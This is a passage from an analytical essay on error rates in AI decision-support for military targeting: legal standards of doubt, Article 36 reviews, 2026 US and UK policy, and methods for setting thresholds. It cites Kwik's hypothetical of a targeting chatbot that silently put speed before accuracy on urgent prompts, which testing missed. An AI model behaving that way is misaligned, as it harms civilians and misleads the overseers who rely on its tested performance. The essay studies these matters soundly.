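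Above this minimum, Haque lets the required certainty vary with the stakes. A soldier who sees three armed men threatening nobody at the moment must be "reasonably convinced" that they are insurgents. If they seem about to attack a similar number of people, the soldier need only be "reasonably confident" of that. If they seem about to attack a much larger group, a "reasonable belief" is enough. The required certainty rises steeply because Haque considers killing an innocent person morally worse than failing to stop someone who may kill.

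Schmitt and Schauss object that this imports moral philosophy into the law. *Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) objects instead that adding the difference between killing and letting die to the minimum counts the same consideration twice. The paper would set the threshold at the preponderance of the evidence, the civil-court standard that usually means "more likely than not". That standard is easy to state but lenient when a machine applies it thousands of times. If every nomination on a list only just met it, nearly half of the people on the list could be civilians.

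The law professor Geoffrey Corn offers a compromise, which Schmitt and Schauss also describe. He borrows the tiers of proof that American courts apply to police searches. Reasonable suspicion would be enough to attack obvious military targets such as tanks, and probable cause would be enough for objects that normally serve civilian purposes. Attacks on civilians who have joined the fighting would need a preponderance of the evidence, and attacks on unconventional targets far from active fighting would need something like clear and convincing proof. Corn gives no percentages, but his tiers suggest that the acceptable error rate should depend on the kind of target.

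The best argument against a single number is that the facts that make doubt reasonable vary between attacks. A photograph of a man with a rifle is stronger evidence that he is a fighter if it was taken beside an insurgent camp than in a town where everyone carries a rifle for protection. Voss concludes that nobody can fix acceptable levels of doubt before an operation. A number can also do harm if officers treat it as permission to attack and stop looking at the evidence.

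The best argument for expressing the required certainty as a number is that software like Lavender already uses one, the cut-off score. Refusing to discuss that score leaves the choice to whoever configures the program. A vague standard also allows abuse. Voss mentions the worry that commanders could exploit it, knowing that no court is likely to test their good faith.

Much of this dispute disappears if the error threshold applies to the system rather than to each attack. An army could bar software that is wrong more than, say, 2% of the time from nominating people as targets, and still require an officer to judge each nomination in context. Meeting that standard would not make any particular attack lawful. Schmitt and Schauss give good reasons not to decide attacks by formula, but those reasons don't count against a minimum standard for the tools.

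Haque, like Schmitt and Schauss, would use balancing to require more certainty about junior militants than about senior ones, because killing junior militants achieves less. This conflicts with one Israeli officer's argument that Lavender's errors were acceptable because junior militants were not worth an officer's time.

### Three stages where a civilian can become a target

Wolf asks where wrong nominations come from, and what an army could do about each source apart from telling the human reviewer to be careful. Wolf uses reports about Lavender as an example, without assuming they are accurate.

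In the first step, legal qualification, lawyers and commanders decide which kinds of people or objects an army may attack. They might decide that every member of an armed group is a lawful target. In the second step, classification, the system and its users classify a particular person as a member of that group or not. In the third step, identification and location, the force decides whether the man in a certain house is that person.

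A mistake in legal qualification affects a whole class of people. States disagree even about the basic rule for armed groups. Schmitt and Schauss think any member is a lawful target, as do many states, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) limits this to members with a continuous combat function. Whether it is an error to nominate a group's full-time accountant could therefore depend on which rule is used. As with the sample check on Lavender, an accuracy test will miss a legal mistake if the testers make it too.

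Wolf found few concrete signs that states planned to use AI for legal qualification, but that may be changing. benvanroo believes Claude is most useful for comparing targets against rules of engagement and legal opinions, which is close to legal qualification even if lawyers still set the categories.

Classification errors often arise because software cannot observe membership of an armed group directly, so it relies on signs that tend to go with membership, which Wolf calls proxy features. A uniform is a good proxy in a conventional war. Because signs such as frequent phone changes are weak proxies, software combines many of them into a score.

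An army that requires more signs before nominating someone as a target will nominate fewer civilians but miss more lawful targets. In Wolf's invented example, someone who shows every sign has a 99% chance of being a lawful target, but only half of the lawful targets show every sign. An army that required every sign would therefore make few wrong nominations but miss half of the lawful targets.

An error in the last stage can undo careful work in the others. NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 because it mistook the embassy for a different building, not because anyone thought an embassy was a lawful target. An attacker tracking a militant's phone can make the same kind of error if the militant has given the phone to his son.

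These errors compound. If 90% of the people on a list are lawful targets, and the tracking software finds the right person 95% of the time, about 85.5% of the strikes will be aimed at a lawful target, though the army might still describe its system as 90% accurate. This calculation assumes that the two kinds of error are unrelated and that the people found by mistake are civilians.

Wolf argues that the duty to verify covers every stage of targeting, because otherwise an attacker could lawfully undo careful legal work by tracking the target sloppily. But the duty requires only what is feasible. Most lawyers take this to mean what is practically possible given humanitarian and military considerations, and Wolf judges it by weighing lives saved against military disadvantages such as delay.

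A precaution achieves more when the system makes more errors. Suppose a twenty-minute check catches half of all wrong nominations. Checking 100 nominations takes about 33 hours. If ten of them are wrong, the check catches five, which is under seven hours of checking for each civilian identified. If only one in 100 is wrong, it takes about 67 hours to catch one. An army can hardly judge whether the check is feasible until it has measured the error rate, so Wolf treats measuring it as a possible precaution too. Wolf also warns that using a system may amount to an indiscriminate attack if its rate of wrong nominations is extremely high and reviewers fail to correct them, but does not say what rate would count as extremely high.

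### From "90% accurate" to "90% sure of this person"

If a system is right 90% of the time, an officer can sometimes be 90% sure of a person it nominates. That estimate is sensible if 90% of the nominations on a list are right and the officer knows nothing about the person except that he is on it. Testers must also have tested that same list and asked the legally relevant question.

The reasoning fails if "accurate" describes a different rate. The invented system from earlier examined 1,000 buildings, of which 120 were lawful targets. If it classified 90% of the lawful targets and 90% of the civilian buildings correctly, it would nominate 108 lawful targets and 88 civilian buildings. An officer looking at one of those nominations should be only 55% sure that the building is a lawful target.

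Even when the 90% does refer to nominations, other evidence can change the chance that a particular person is a fighter. Wolf gives a hypothetical in which someone who matches nine signs has a 90% chance of being a fighter, but the chance drops to 0.1% once the officer learns that the person is a woman. Less obvious facts can have a similar effect. Suppose that 90 of 100 nominated men are fighters, and that one of the fighters and five of the ten civilians have phones that are in a primary school every weekday morning. An officer who learns this about a nominated man's phone should put the chance that he is a fighter at one in six, even though 90% of the nominated men are fighters.

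Errors may also cluster in certain groups. Wolf describes software trained on data in which the fighters mostly belonged to one ethnic group and the civilians to another. In a place where the civilians also belong to the first group, the software may mark many of them as fighters. If a system makes 1,000 nominations and 100 are wrong, 90% are correct overall. But if 60 of the wrong ones fall among 100 nominated civil defence workers, the chance that a nomination is correct is only 40% for a civil defence worker and about 96% for everyone else. An officer who knows that a nominated man is a civil defence worker and still relies on the 90% average is ignoring relevant information.

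An attack can be unlawful even when 90% is the right estimate given what the attacker knows, because the attacker could feasibly have checked further. Article 57 requires a reasonable effort to verify, however confident the attacker is. If a drone overhead could show within ten minutes whether the man on the list is a fighter or a baker, and nothing urgent prevents the wait, the officer must normally look.

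### Acting on a system's output alone

The legal test is whether the attacker did what was feasible and whether the remaining doubt was acceptable in the circumstances. The treaty does not forbid an attack merely because the information came from a machine. When a radar detects an incoming missile, for example, its operators may have only seconds to respond and no second source, so firing on the radar data alone can be reasonable.

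That defence is much weaker when an army bombs people in their homes, because they are usually not about to attack anyone and there is often time to look at the evidence. If the officers' accounts of Lavender are accurate, the raw intelligence existed and the army didn't require them to examine it. Fifty analysts working eight hours a day could have spent twenty minutes on each of the 37,000 names in about a month. The army might answer that it needed those analysts elsewhere, and the law allows it to take that into account. But it would have to show that their other work outweighed the benefit of catching some of the errors, which is large at a 10% error rate. The IDF says its directives do require analysts to verify each target independently. If analysts did this, they were not acting on the output alone.

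A high probability may not meet Haque's requirement about the amount of evidence. Suppose 90% of the men in a village are fighters and a soldier picks one at random. The man is 90% likely to be a fighter, but the soldier has no evidence about him in particular, and few people would call the soldier's belief that he is a fighter reasonable. A targeting system usually has better grounds because it uses facts about the person, such as his contacts and movements. But an officer who sees only a name and a score cannot tell whether the score rests on strong evidence or just a loose resemblance to known fighters.

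Whether an officer may lawfully rely on a system therefore depends on facts that an accuracy figure does not include, such as how urgent the attack was and what other information the officer could have checked. A low error rate makes reliance easier to defend, especially when there is no time for further checks. But neither a low error rate nor a legal review that approved the system before its first use gives officers general permission to skip verification.

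### Why proportionality is a separate question

Even if a fighter is correctly identified, attacking him is unlawful under the rule of proportionality, in Articles 51 and 57, if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Schmitt and Schauss note that some delegates at the drafting conference objected to comparing civilian harm with military advantage because the two have no common unit. In its commentary on the treaty, the ICRC concedes that the rule leaves commanders a fairly broad margin of judgement.

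Mistaken identity concerns whether the person or object is a lawful target at all, while proportionality concerns the harm that an attack on a lawful target would do to others. If a system correctly nominates a junior fighter asleep in a house with ten civilians, bombing the house could still be grossly disproportionate. Aiming at a civilian is unlawful even if few deaths are expected. If the software mistakes a plumber alone in a field for a fighter, an officer who has good reason to doubt that he is a fighter may not attack him, even though nobody else is at risk.

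Doubt about whether a target is military also affects how much civilian harm is acceptable. If a commander is only 60% sure that a building is an enemy headquarters, the expected advantage of destroying it is smaller than if the commander were certain, so less civilian harm is acceptable. A limit on wrong nominations does not cover doubt about how many people are inside. An army that relies on a model both to identify targets and to estimate how many people are in or near them therefore needs a separate error limit for each task.

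## Who approves such a system, and whether any rule sets a number

Before an officer uses a language model to help choose targets, several groups may have to approve its use. Government lawyers may check that the force can use it lawfully, testers may measure how well it works, and officials may apply their ministry's policy on AI. The company that built the model may attach terms to the sale. Any of them could insist on a maximum error rate, but no public rule requires them to, and some of the existing rules may not apply to software that only advises.

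### Legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would forbid using it in some or all circumstances. Lawyers call this a legal review. The duty also applies in peacetime, so that a state can find a problem before the weapon reaches a battlefield.

Few states seem to comply. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct reviews, although more than 170 have joined the treaty. States usually keep their reviews secret, so the true number may be higher. Outside the treaty, only Israel and the United States are known to conduct reviews. The United States conducts them as a matter of policy and denies that customary law requires them. Israel calls reviews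 the best way to ensure that it uses only lawful means of warfare, but it doesn't describe them as a duty either.

The treaty does not say who must carry out a review, so a standing committee, a single official or even a commander in the field may do it. Buchan doubts that commanders could review an AI system, because they would have to understand its training and test results, often without access to the engineers. A state that buys a system must also review it itself and cannot rely on the manufacturer's claims, including its accuracy figures, or on another state's approval.

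Reviewers decide whether a force can use the system lawfully, not how efficient it is. Error rates still matter, because an army can hardly respect the distinction between civilians and fighters with a system that cannot tell them apart. But Article 36 sets no error-rate threshold, and neither do the rules on doubt about targets.

### Software that only advises

Article 36 plainly requires a review of a missile, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers a language model that drafts a targeting file on a warehouse, since the model injures nobody by itself.

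The answer depends on three terms that the treaty leaves undefined. A weapon is generally something a force can use to carry out attacks. States often extend the definition to weapon systems, which include any part integral to the weapon, such as the sensor that guides a missile. Buchan counts the whole of Iron Dome, Israel's air-defence system, as a weapon system because it goes from detecting a rocket to firing an interceptor without interruption.

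Lavender is harder to call part of a weapon system because people made the final decision to strike. Buchan argues that it was instead a "means of warfare", a term that covers equipment that is not a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. Software that helps analysts find the enemy has that effect even if a person makes the final decision, whereas software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate does not. By this reasoning, Maven would need a review, and so would a language model that helps its users assess targets.

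The weakness of Buchan's test is its breadth. Buchan quotes with approval the view that a surveillance system needs a review if it collects and processes information for targeting. An intelligence agency could say that about most of its computers. A narrower proposal from legal scholarship would require a review only if the software meets four criteria:

- It makes the law of war harder to apply.
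- It is integral to military decisions.
- It has a significant impact on operations.
- It contributes to critical offensive capabilities.

A model that ranks targets meets all four. Translation is a harder case. The mistranslated text message in the Airwars story was integral to the decisions that followed, but the same software could also translate a letter about catering. It makes more sense to review a particular use than a product. A force might then need to review a model its clerks have used for years once analysts want to use it for targeting. Buchan similarly holds that a state must review police surveillance software as soon as it decides the software has a military use.

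The dispute matters most in the United States, which reviews weapons and weapon systems but not other means of warfare. If a human decision is enough to separate software from the weapon, the software falls outside the review as long as an officer clicks "approve", however little the officer checks. Buchan's reading fits the purpose of Article 36 better, because states hold reviews to prevent unlawful attacks, and bad advice from software can cause those just as a bad sensor can.

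### What reviewers can do with an error rate

Reviewers can approve a system, reject it or approve it with conditions. Buchan imagines an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that selects its own targets. In tests, it distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewers can then give commanders a checklist that limits the vehicle to the conditions in which it works. Australia's official guide also allows reviewers to find a system generally lawful but attach "employment considerations".

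The same approach would suit a language model. Suppose tests show that 2% of its nominations are wrong when the reports were written in English and 9% when they were machine-translated from Arabic. Reviewers could approve the model for English reports only. They could also require that no more than 3% of its nominations be wrong in any approved use. Article 36 allows such a condition but doesn't require it.

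Buchan gives four reasons why reviewers may hesitate to trust the test results. Engineers often cannot explain why a modern AI system behaves as it does, so a good score may be "more luck than judgement". The training data may be biased or incomplete. A system that keeps learning may change after the test. An enemy may also hack the system or disguise a school bus as a military vehicle.

The worry about luck is overstated if the test is large and resembles real use. A system that correctly classifies 9,900 of 10,000 varied cases is not just lucky, even if nobody can explain how. The lack of an explanation becomes a serious problem when conditions change, because nobody can predict which of the system's abilities will still work.

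If the technical experts can't reassure the reviewers, Buchan suggests strict conditions, such as using the system only for defence, only in stable surroundings, or only under direct human control. Requiring direct human control adds little for decision support, where a person already has to approve each target, unless the reviewers also specify what that person must check.

### How long an approval lasts

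A limit has little value unless somebody remeasures the error rate when the system or its surroundings change. Article 36 applies to "new" weapons and means of warfare. Buchan thinks that an existing system becomes new after a material change, but that states don't have to review it continuously. Modifying network-defence software to attack the enemy's network is a material change, while making a drone lighter to save fuel is not.

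Replacing one company's language model with another's falls between these examples. The job stays the same, but the new model may make different mistakes. Britain's stated practice would probably require another review, since it applies to "any change" in a system's use or capability. The need for a review is less certain under Buchan's test, though a model that mistakes twice as many civilians for fighters has surely changed in a legally relevant way.

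A harder problem arises when people discover something new about a system that has not changed. Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, a paper from the Asser Institute in The Hague, gives a hypothetical example. An army uses a chatbot to help officers analyse targets, and the chatbot performs reliably in tests. After a month of operations, an outside organisation reveals that many of the approved targets were civilians. The officers, under pressure, had written their prompts in an urgent tone, which the model treated as an instruction to put speed before accuracy. The model had always responded to urgent prompts this way, but the testers had not discovered it.

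This could let a model pass a limit in testing and then exceed it in use. Suppose the model is wrong in 2% of its answers to calm prompts and 15% of its answers to urgent ones. If one test prompt in twenty is urgent, the testers will measure an error rate of about 2.7%, and the model will pass a 3% limit. If half the prompts are urgent during an offensive, the rate will be 8.5%. Most rules on repeating a review would not apply, because nobody has altered the software. A Belgian clause might apply, because it requires a new evaluation if relevant new information appears after the review, and on its face it doesn't require any change to the weapon itself.

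Kwik proposes that reviewers treat every approval as provisional. They would collect data from operations without waiting for complaints, and could revise or withdraw an approval at once. Kwik thinks withdrawal would be reasonable in the chatbot's case. Telling officers to write calmly might not be enough, since a model that responds to urgency may respond to other moods.

Kwik offers this as best practice and concedes that the treaty's wording doesn't support a duty to keep reviewing a system after its adoption. Repeated reviews would also be expensive, especially for smaller states, and probably too slow to stop the harm in a one-month operation. Buchan's position and Kwik's can be combined, however. Reviewers could approve a system once, on condition that the force measures its error rate at fixed intervals and stops using it if the rate exceeds a stated maximum. They would need to meet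 again only if the system exceeded that maximum.

### American rules in 2026

The best-known American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems and is meant to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures. Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before they enter service. They must approve a weapon again if changes to its algorithms, targets or intended operating environment take it well outside what they approved.

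The directive covers an image detector inside a missile, but probably not a platform like Maven, because staff make the decisions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system. That would bring much more decision-support software under the directive.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year. It isn't clear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, written while the update was pending, says people routinely confuse the categories of autonomous weapon.

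President Trump's memorandum also rescinds National Security Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance". That guidance presumably includes the framework for AI in national security that the Biden administration issued alongside National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024. The framework barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless the system had been rigorously tested and trained staff oversaw it. This rule covered decision support directly and came closer to addressing error rates, but the framework did not define how accurate the estimates had to be.

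The new memorandum applies to AI throughout the military and the intelligence agencies, so it covers software that only advises. It requires testing and calls for systems to be reliable, defined as the ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". Because somebody else has to decide what is required, an army could meet this definition with a system that is wrong 1% of the time or 20% of the time, depending on what it had asked for.

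More detail may exist in documents that aren't public. The memorandum called for a classified annex and a general policy on the use of AI within 90 days. It also gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until early October, to submit standard methods for testing AI. Those methods could include numerical limits, but the memorandum doesn't require any, and it requires publication only "where appropriate".

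The Pentagon's main change in 2026 was to limit what suppliers can forbid. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy on 9 January requiring companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Because the law sets no maximum error rate, a contract written to this standard doesn't set one either.

In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a program of record, a status that normally gives a system its own budget line and formal requirements. If the Pentagon has set a maximum error rate for Maven, it would probably be in those requirements, but no such figure is public.

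Congress may add its own rules. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the fiscal year 2027 defence authorisation act, the annual law that sets military policy. According to Liang, the draft would write the directive's review process into law and require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to check that systems work "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries".

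These provisions would make an error rate much easier to calculate, but as Liang describes them, they do not cap it. The testing requires systems to be "sufficiently robust", which leaves the testers to decide what is sufficient. There may also be fewer testers, because the Pentagon asked Congress to cut the testing office's budget by two-thirds.

The House version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. As late as mid-October, the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's had passed only in committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The Senate's provisions on AI were still proposals at that point.

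### Britain, NATO and the United Nations

Britain's main rulebook is Joint Service Publication 936, on dependable AI, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. It applies to AI across defence, including software that only gives advice. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, it calls for "appropriate human oversight". Under the ministry's wider policy, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, AI should perform within acceptable parameters, and staff should keep testing and reviewing those parameters as the system or its surroundings change.

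Of the public policies, this one comes closest to describing an error-rate threshold. The phrase "acceptable parameters" implies that somebody has written down the limits, and the further testing addresses part of Kwik's concern. But the ministry leaves the figures to the people responsible for each system. A team could set a limit of 1% or 15% and comply with the policy either way, and outsiders would not know which it had chosen.

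NATO adopted its principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021 and revised them in 2024. They require "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. NATO also asks members to define what each system is for and test it for that purpose throughout its life. Such testing would at least stop a force from citing a model's score on English summaries as evidence that it can rank targets. The principles contain no minimum score, and each member applies them through its own procedures.

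The most developed United Nations talks concern autonomous weapons. An expert group in Geneva has discussed them for years, and governments are still debating whether to write a treaty. The Cove reports that 42 states, not including Australia, called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement to the group in September 2025. Even if the group agreed on that phrase, it would apply to autonomous weapons, so an officer who approves a model's nominations after 20 seconds might satisfy it or might not be covered by it. The General Assembly began a broader discussion of military AI in 2024, but this has not produced binding rules on decision support.

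### What the supplier can insist on

A company that sells a model can restrict the model's use by contract. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. In early 2026 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove these limits. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon took what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against it and ordered contractors to stop using Claude. Anthropic challenged that order in court.

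Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that leading AI models were not yet reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and that using them this way would endanger soldiers and civilians. The Pentagon replied that it had no wish to use AI in weapons without human involvement, but that the military must be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose and a company should not dictate its operational decisions. The two sides therefore argued mostly about who should decide how the military uses Claude. Neither published an error rate for Claude or the highest error rate it would accept.

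The dispute also had little to do with advice to human decision-makers, because Anthropic's two exclusions left the military free to use Claude to help people choose targets, as it did through Maven. Such terms restrict what a model may be used for but set no standard for its performance. A supplier could in principle guarantee a maximum error rate for a stated task, as manufacturers guarantee a missile's range, but no public contract for a language model does so.

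The June memorandum turned much of the Pentagon's position into general policy. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, unless the agencies grant a waiver of up to a year. According to Fudan University, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis links the clause on blocking and modifying systems directly to the dispute with Anthropic.

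The clause helps an error-rate threshold by stopping a company from quietly replacing the model that the military tested with one that makes different mistakes. But if the company discovers a dangerous fault, like the reaction to urgent prompts in Kwik's example, it can't withdraw the model by itself and can only warn the government.

### Why officials leave the number to commanders

| Rule or policy | Covers software that only advises? | Demands testing? | Names a maximum error rate? |
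|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Disputed | Not expressly, but reviewers need test results | No |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023 text) | Probably not, unless it is part of a weapon system | Yes | No |
| US memorandum of June 2026 | Yes | Yes | No |
| British policy, including JSP 936 | Yes | Yes | No |
| NATO principles | Yes | Yes | No |

Officials give three main reasons for leaving such judgements to commanders. The first is that circumstances differ. Britain's manual on the law of armed conflict says that commanders must judge what is reasonable from what they know at the time, and Buchan agrees that they usually understand the battlefield better than a reviewer at headquarters. The second is accountability. The June memorandum keeps commanders responsible for the use of AI "at every level of command", and describes an unbroken chain of responsibility from elected leaders to the soldiers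 who carry out a mission. The third is speed. The White House blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that delayed the adoption of AI.

As in the legal dispute over a number, the argument that circumstances vary counts against setting a fixed figure for each strike, but not against setting one for the software. Commanders are also badly placed to measure the software's error rate. Even an officer who checked 30 nominations and later learned that all were correct could not rule out an error rate of nearly 10%. Measuring the rate properly takes many more cases and reliable ground truth, which testers can gather but an officer on shift usually can't.

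It is fair to hold commanders responsible for relying on a system they knew to be wrong one time in ten, but if nobody has told them the error rate, they will be answering for a risk they had no way to judge. A published maximum error rate would give them some idea of how much checking the system's advice needs.

The White House has a better case on speed. Companies replace their models every few months, so a force that tested each version thoroughly could always be using an old one. That is a disadvantage if the newer model makes fewer mistakes, but a force can't know whether it does until somebody has tested it.

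Outsiders cannot be sure that no limit exists, because governments classify most legal reviews and a ministry may have set a figure for a particular system without announcing it. Such a figure could still restrain the force using the system. But if the ministry relaxed it during a war, as reportedly happened with Lavender's cut-off score, outsiders would not learn of the change.

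## Choosing a maximum error rate

No public rule sets a maximum error rate, so a force that wants one has to choose its own. It could weigh the harm of a wrong nomination against the harm of a miss, require the software to do at least as well as people, copy limits that already apply to weapons, or derive a rate from the total number of wrong nominations it is willing to risk. Some critics reject all four methods because they think no rate is acceptable. Unless otherwise noted, "error rate" below means the share of nominations that are wrong.

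### Weighing a wrong nomination against a miss

Suppose the software puts the probability that a building is a lawful target at p. If the force nominates the building, there is a 1 − p chance that the nomination is wrong, at a cost of C. If the force leaves it alone, there is a chance p that it has missed a lawful target, at a cost of M. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Nominating the building then has the lower expected cost if

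(1 − p) × C < p × M.

Adding p × C to both sides gives C < p × (C + M), so the force should nominate only if p exceeds the threshold

t = C / (C + M).

The value of t depends only on how bad a wrong nomination is relative to a miss. If a wrong nomination is nine times as bad, t is 0.90. If it is 99 times as bad, t is 0.99. The algebra is the same as in the simplified formula for attacks in the legal debate, but here it applies to nominations, which a person can still reject.

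This threshold applies to each nomination, not to the average error rate.

| Probability given by the software | Buildings | Lawful targets | Civilian buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 200 | 199 | 1 |
| 95% | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| 80% | 50 | 40 | 10 |

With t at 0.90, the force nominates 300 buildings, of which six (2%) are civilian, and misses 40 lawful targets. With t at 0.99, it nominates 200, of which one is civilian, and misses 135. The stricter threshold avoids five wrong nominations but adds 95 misses, so it is worth adopting only if a wrong nomination is more than 19 times as bad as a miss.

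If the force had only a 5% limit on its average error rate, it could nominate all 350 buildings, because 16 expected errors in 350 is about 4.6%. The list would then include 50 buildings that each have a one in five chance of being civilian, because the low error rate among the other 300 would keep the average under the limit. A force therefore needs a minimum probability for each nomination as well as a limit on the average. Both depend on good calibration, since the formula is useless if buildings that the software rates as 95% likely to be lawful targets are lawful only 70% of the time.

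The formula can also be used in reverse to find the relative weight of the two errors that a decision implies. Lavender's 10% error rate was an average over a list, and the names nearest the cut-off were probably wrong more often. If a quarter of those names were wrong, keeping them on the list made sense only if wrongly nominating a civilian was at most three times as bad as missing a junior militant. There is no evidence that anyone in the army did this calculation.

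The expected harm from a wrong nomination depends on how likely reviewers are to reject it. Suppose that bombing a civilian home is 99 times as bad as missing a fighter's home. If reviewers catch no wrong nominations, the threshold t should be 0.99. If they reject half, the expected harm from each one halves, the ratio falls to 49.5 and t falls to 0.98. If they reject nine in ten, t is only about 0.91. This gives a force a reason to assume that its reviewers are excellent, because a lower threshold lets it nominate more targets. Until someone has measured how many errors the reviewers catch, it is safer to assume that they catch none and keep t at 0.99.

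The harm from missing a target also varies. A force that misses a junior fighter at home may find him again next week, but a rocket launcher it misses may fire on a town within the hour. If missing the launcher is 11 times as bad as missing the fighter, and a wrong nomination is 99 times as bad as missing the fighter, then t is 0.99 for the fighter and 0.90 for the launcher.

Engineers have no special authority to set the ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a wrong nomination, because neither is a technical quantity. But any engineer who picks a default cut-off has in effect set that ratio. Field commanders know the most about the harm a miss would do in their area, but they have a conflict of interest. A missed launcher may kill their own soldiers, while the people who suffer from wrong nominations have no say at headquarters. It would be better for a minister who answers to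 a parliament to set a minimum t for each kind of target, and for commanders to be allowed to raise it but not lower it. The minimum also has to comply with the law on doubt, which the formula doesn't include.

Nobody can measure these harms precisely, as Schmitt and Schauss warned about their own inequality, but a rough ratio is enough to rule out some thresholds. A minister who is sure only that a wrong nomination is between 9 and 99 times as bad as a miss can rule out every threshold below 0.90.

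### Matching or beating people

A force could avoid arguing about how harmful mistakes are by requiring the software to make no more of them than people do. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser, proposed a similar comparison for autonomous weapons in a 2018 report for the American research organisation CNA. He wants states to compare how often attacks hit the wrong people with and without autonomy. He suggests that if the rate is lower with autonomy, using it might even count as a feasible precaution under Article 57.

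Nobody has published the human error rate. The most detailed evidence comes from *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021), a New York Times investigation. The newspaper obtained 1,311 US military assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria, 216 of which the military had judged credible. According to these records, misidentification played a part in 4% of cases. When reporters visited casualty sites, they found that it was a major factor in 17% of incidents, which accounted for nearly a third of the civilian deaths and injuries. CNA attributes about half of all civilian casualties caused by US forces in Afghanistan to misidentification. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for men with weapons.

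These figures are shares of the incidents in which civilians came to harm. They leave out every strike that harmed no civilians, so they are not error rates. To convert them into a rate per strike, we need to know what share of all strikes harm civilians. Khan and a sociologist had earlier investigated 103 airstrikes in northern Iraq and found that one in five killed a civilian, according to GIJN's *How the NYT’s Pulitzer-Winning Series Exposed Civilian Deaths in the Air War*. Multiplying the figures by one fifth gives very rough estimates of the rate per strike.

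| Basis for the share due to misidentification | Share of harmful incidents | Implied share of all strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon records, Iraq and Syria | 4% | 0.8% |
| Sites that reporters visited | 17% | 3.4% |
| CNA, Afghanistan | about 50% | about 10% |

These estimates combine different wars and samples, and they omit attacks on misidentified buildings that happened to be empty. They also differ so widely that software that was wrong 3% of the time would be much worse than people by the first estimate and much better by the last. Khan found a rate of civilian deaths per strike that was 31 times the Pentagon's, and using the Pentagon's rate in the first row would give one misidentification in about 4,000 strikes.

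The spread exists partly because the military rarely investigates on the ground. Its officials interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two of the recorded cases. Khan quotes a dissenting footnote to a 2018 study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, in which Lewis and a colleague wrote that with few troops on the ground one should expect "a systematic undercounting of misidentifications".

The military also classifies some misidentifications as collateral damage. In July 2016, American special forces bombed three "staging areas" near the Syrian hamlet of Tokhar and reported killing 85 fighters. A military investigation concluded that between seven and 24 civilians "intermixed" with the fighters might have died, which makes the case one of collateral damage. Khan found that the staging areas were houses where villagers were sheltering, and that more than 120 villagers died. If the villagers are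 right that no fighters were near the houses, the official count of misidentifications leaves out one of the worst of the war.

Newer figures have similar problems, since they don't show how many of the dead were victims of misidentification. *U.S. airstrikes killed over 150 civilians in Yemen* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's review of three strikes in April 2025 found they had killed 153 civilians. *Pentagon Admits To Committing Major Civilian Massacres in Yemen Last Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the monitoring group Yemen Data Project counted at least 238 civilian deaths in the whole campaign. The deadliest of the three strikes, for example, hit its intended target, a fuel port.

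The count also depends on who qualifies as a civilian. The same Pentagon report says that American strikes on boats killed no civilians. *Total Whitewash* (Turse, 2026) quotes government officials who called that claim "sickening" and a "joke". If a government treats everyone aboard a boat as a lawful target, its error rate for strikes on boats is zero by definition.

The fair comparison is between a model's nominations and those that analysts make from the same evidence. Even a reliable error rate for strikes would be the wrong baseline, because strikes have already passed through review. The closest public example of a fair comparison is the tank test reported by The Kyiv Independent, in which soldiers beat Maven, but it did not measure wrong nominations.

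The human error rate depends on the procedures people follow. From 2009, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan paid more attention to civilians when planning operations, for instance by first establishing what normal daily life looked like in an area. CNA found that civilian casualties fell with no apparent loss of mission effectiveness. Software should therefore have to make fewer errors than people who follow the best known procedures. Making fewer errors than rushed people who work from poor video is a much lower standard, and a force could meet it by neglecting its analysts.

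### Limits borrowed from weapons

Armed forces do set numerical limits for other things that can kill the wrong people.

| Limit | What it counts | Whom it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1% | Cluster submunitions that fail to explode | People who enter the area later |
| Between one in a million and one in 1,000, depending on the phase | Fuzes that arm too early | The force's own troops |
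| Non-combatant casualty cut-off value, a number of deaths | Civilian deaths expected from one strike | People near a target |

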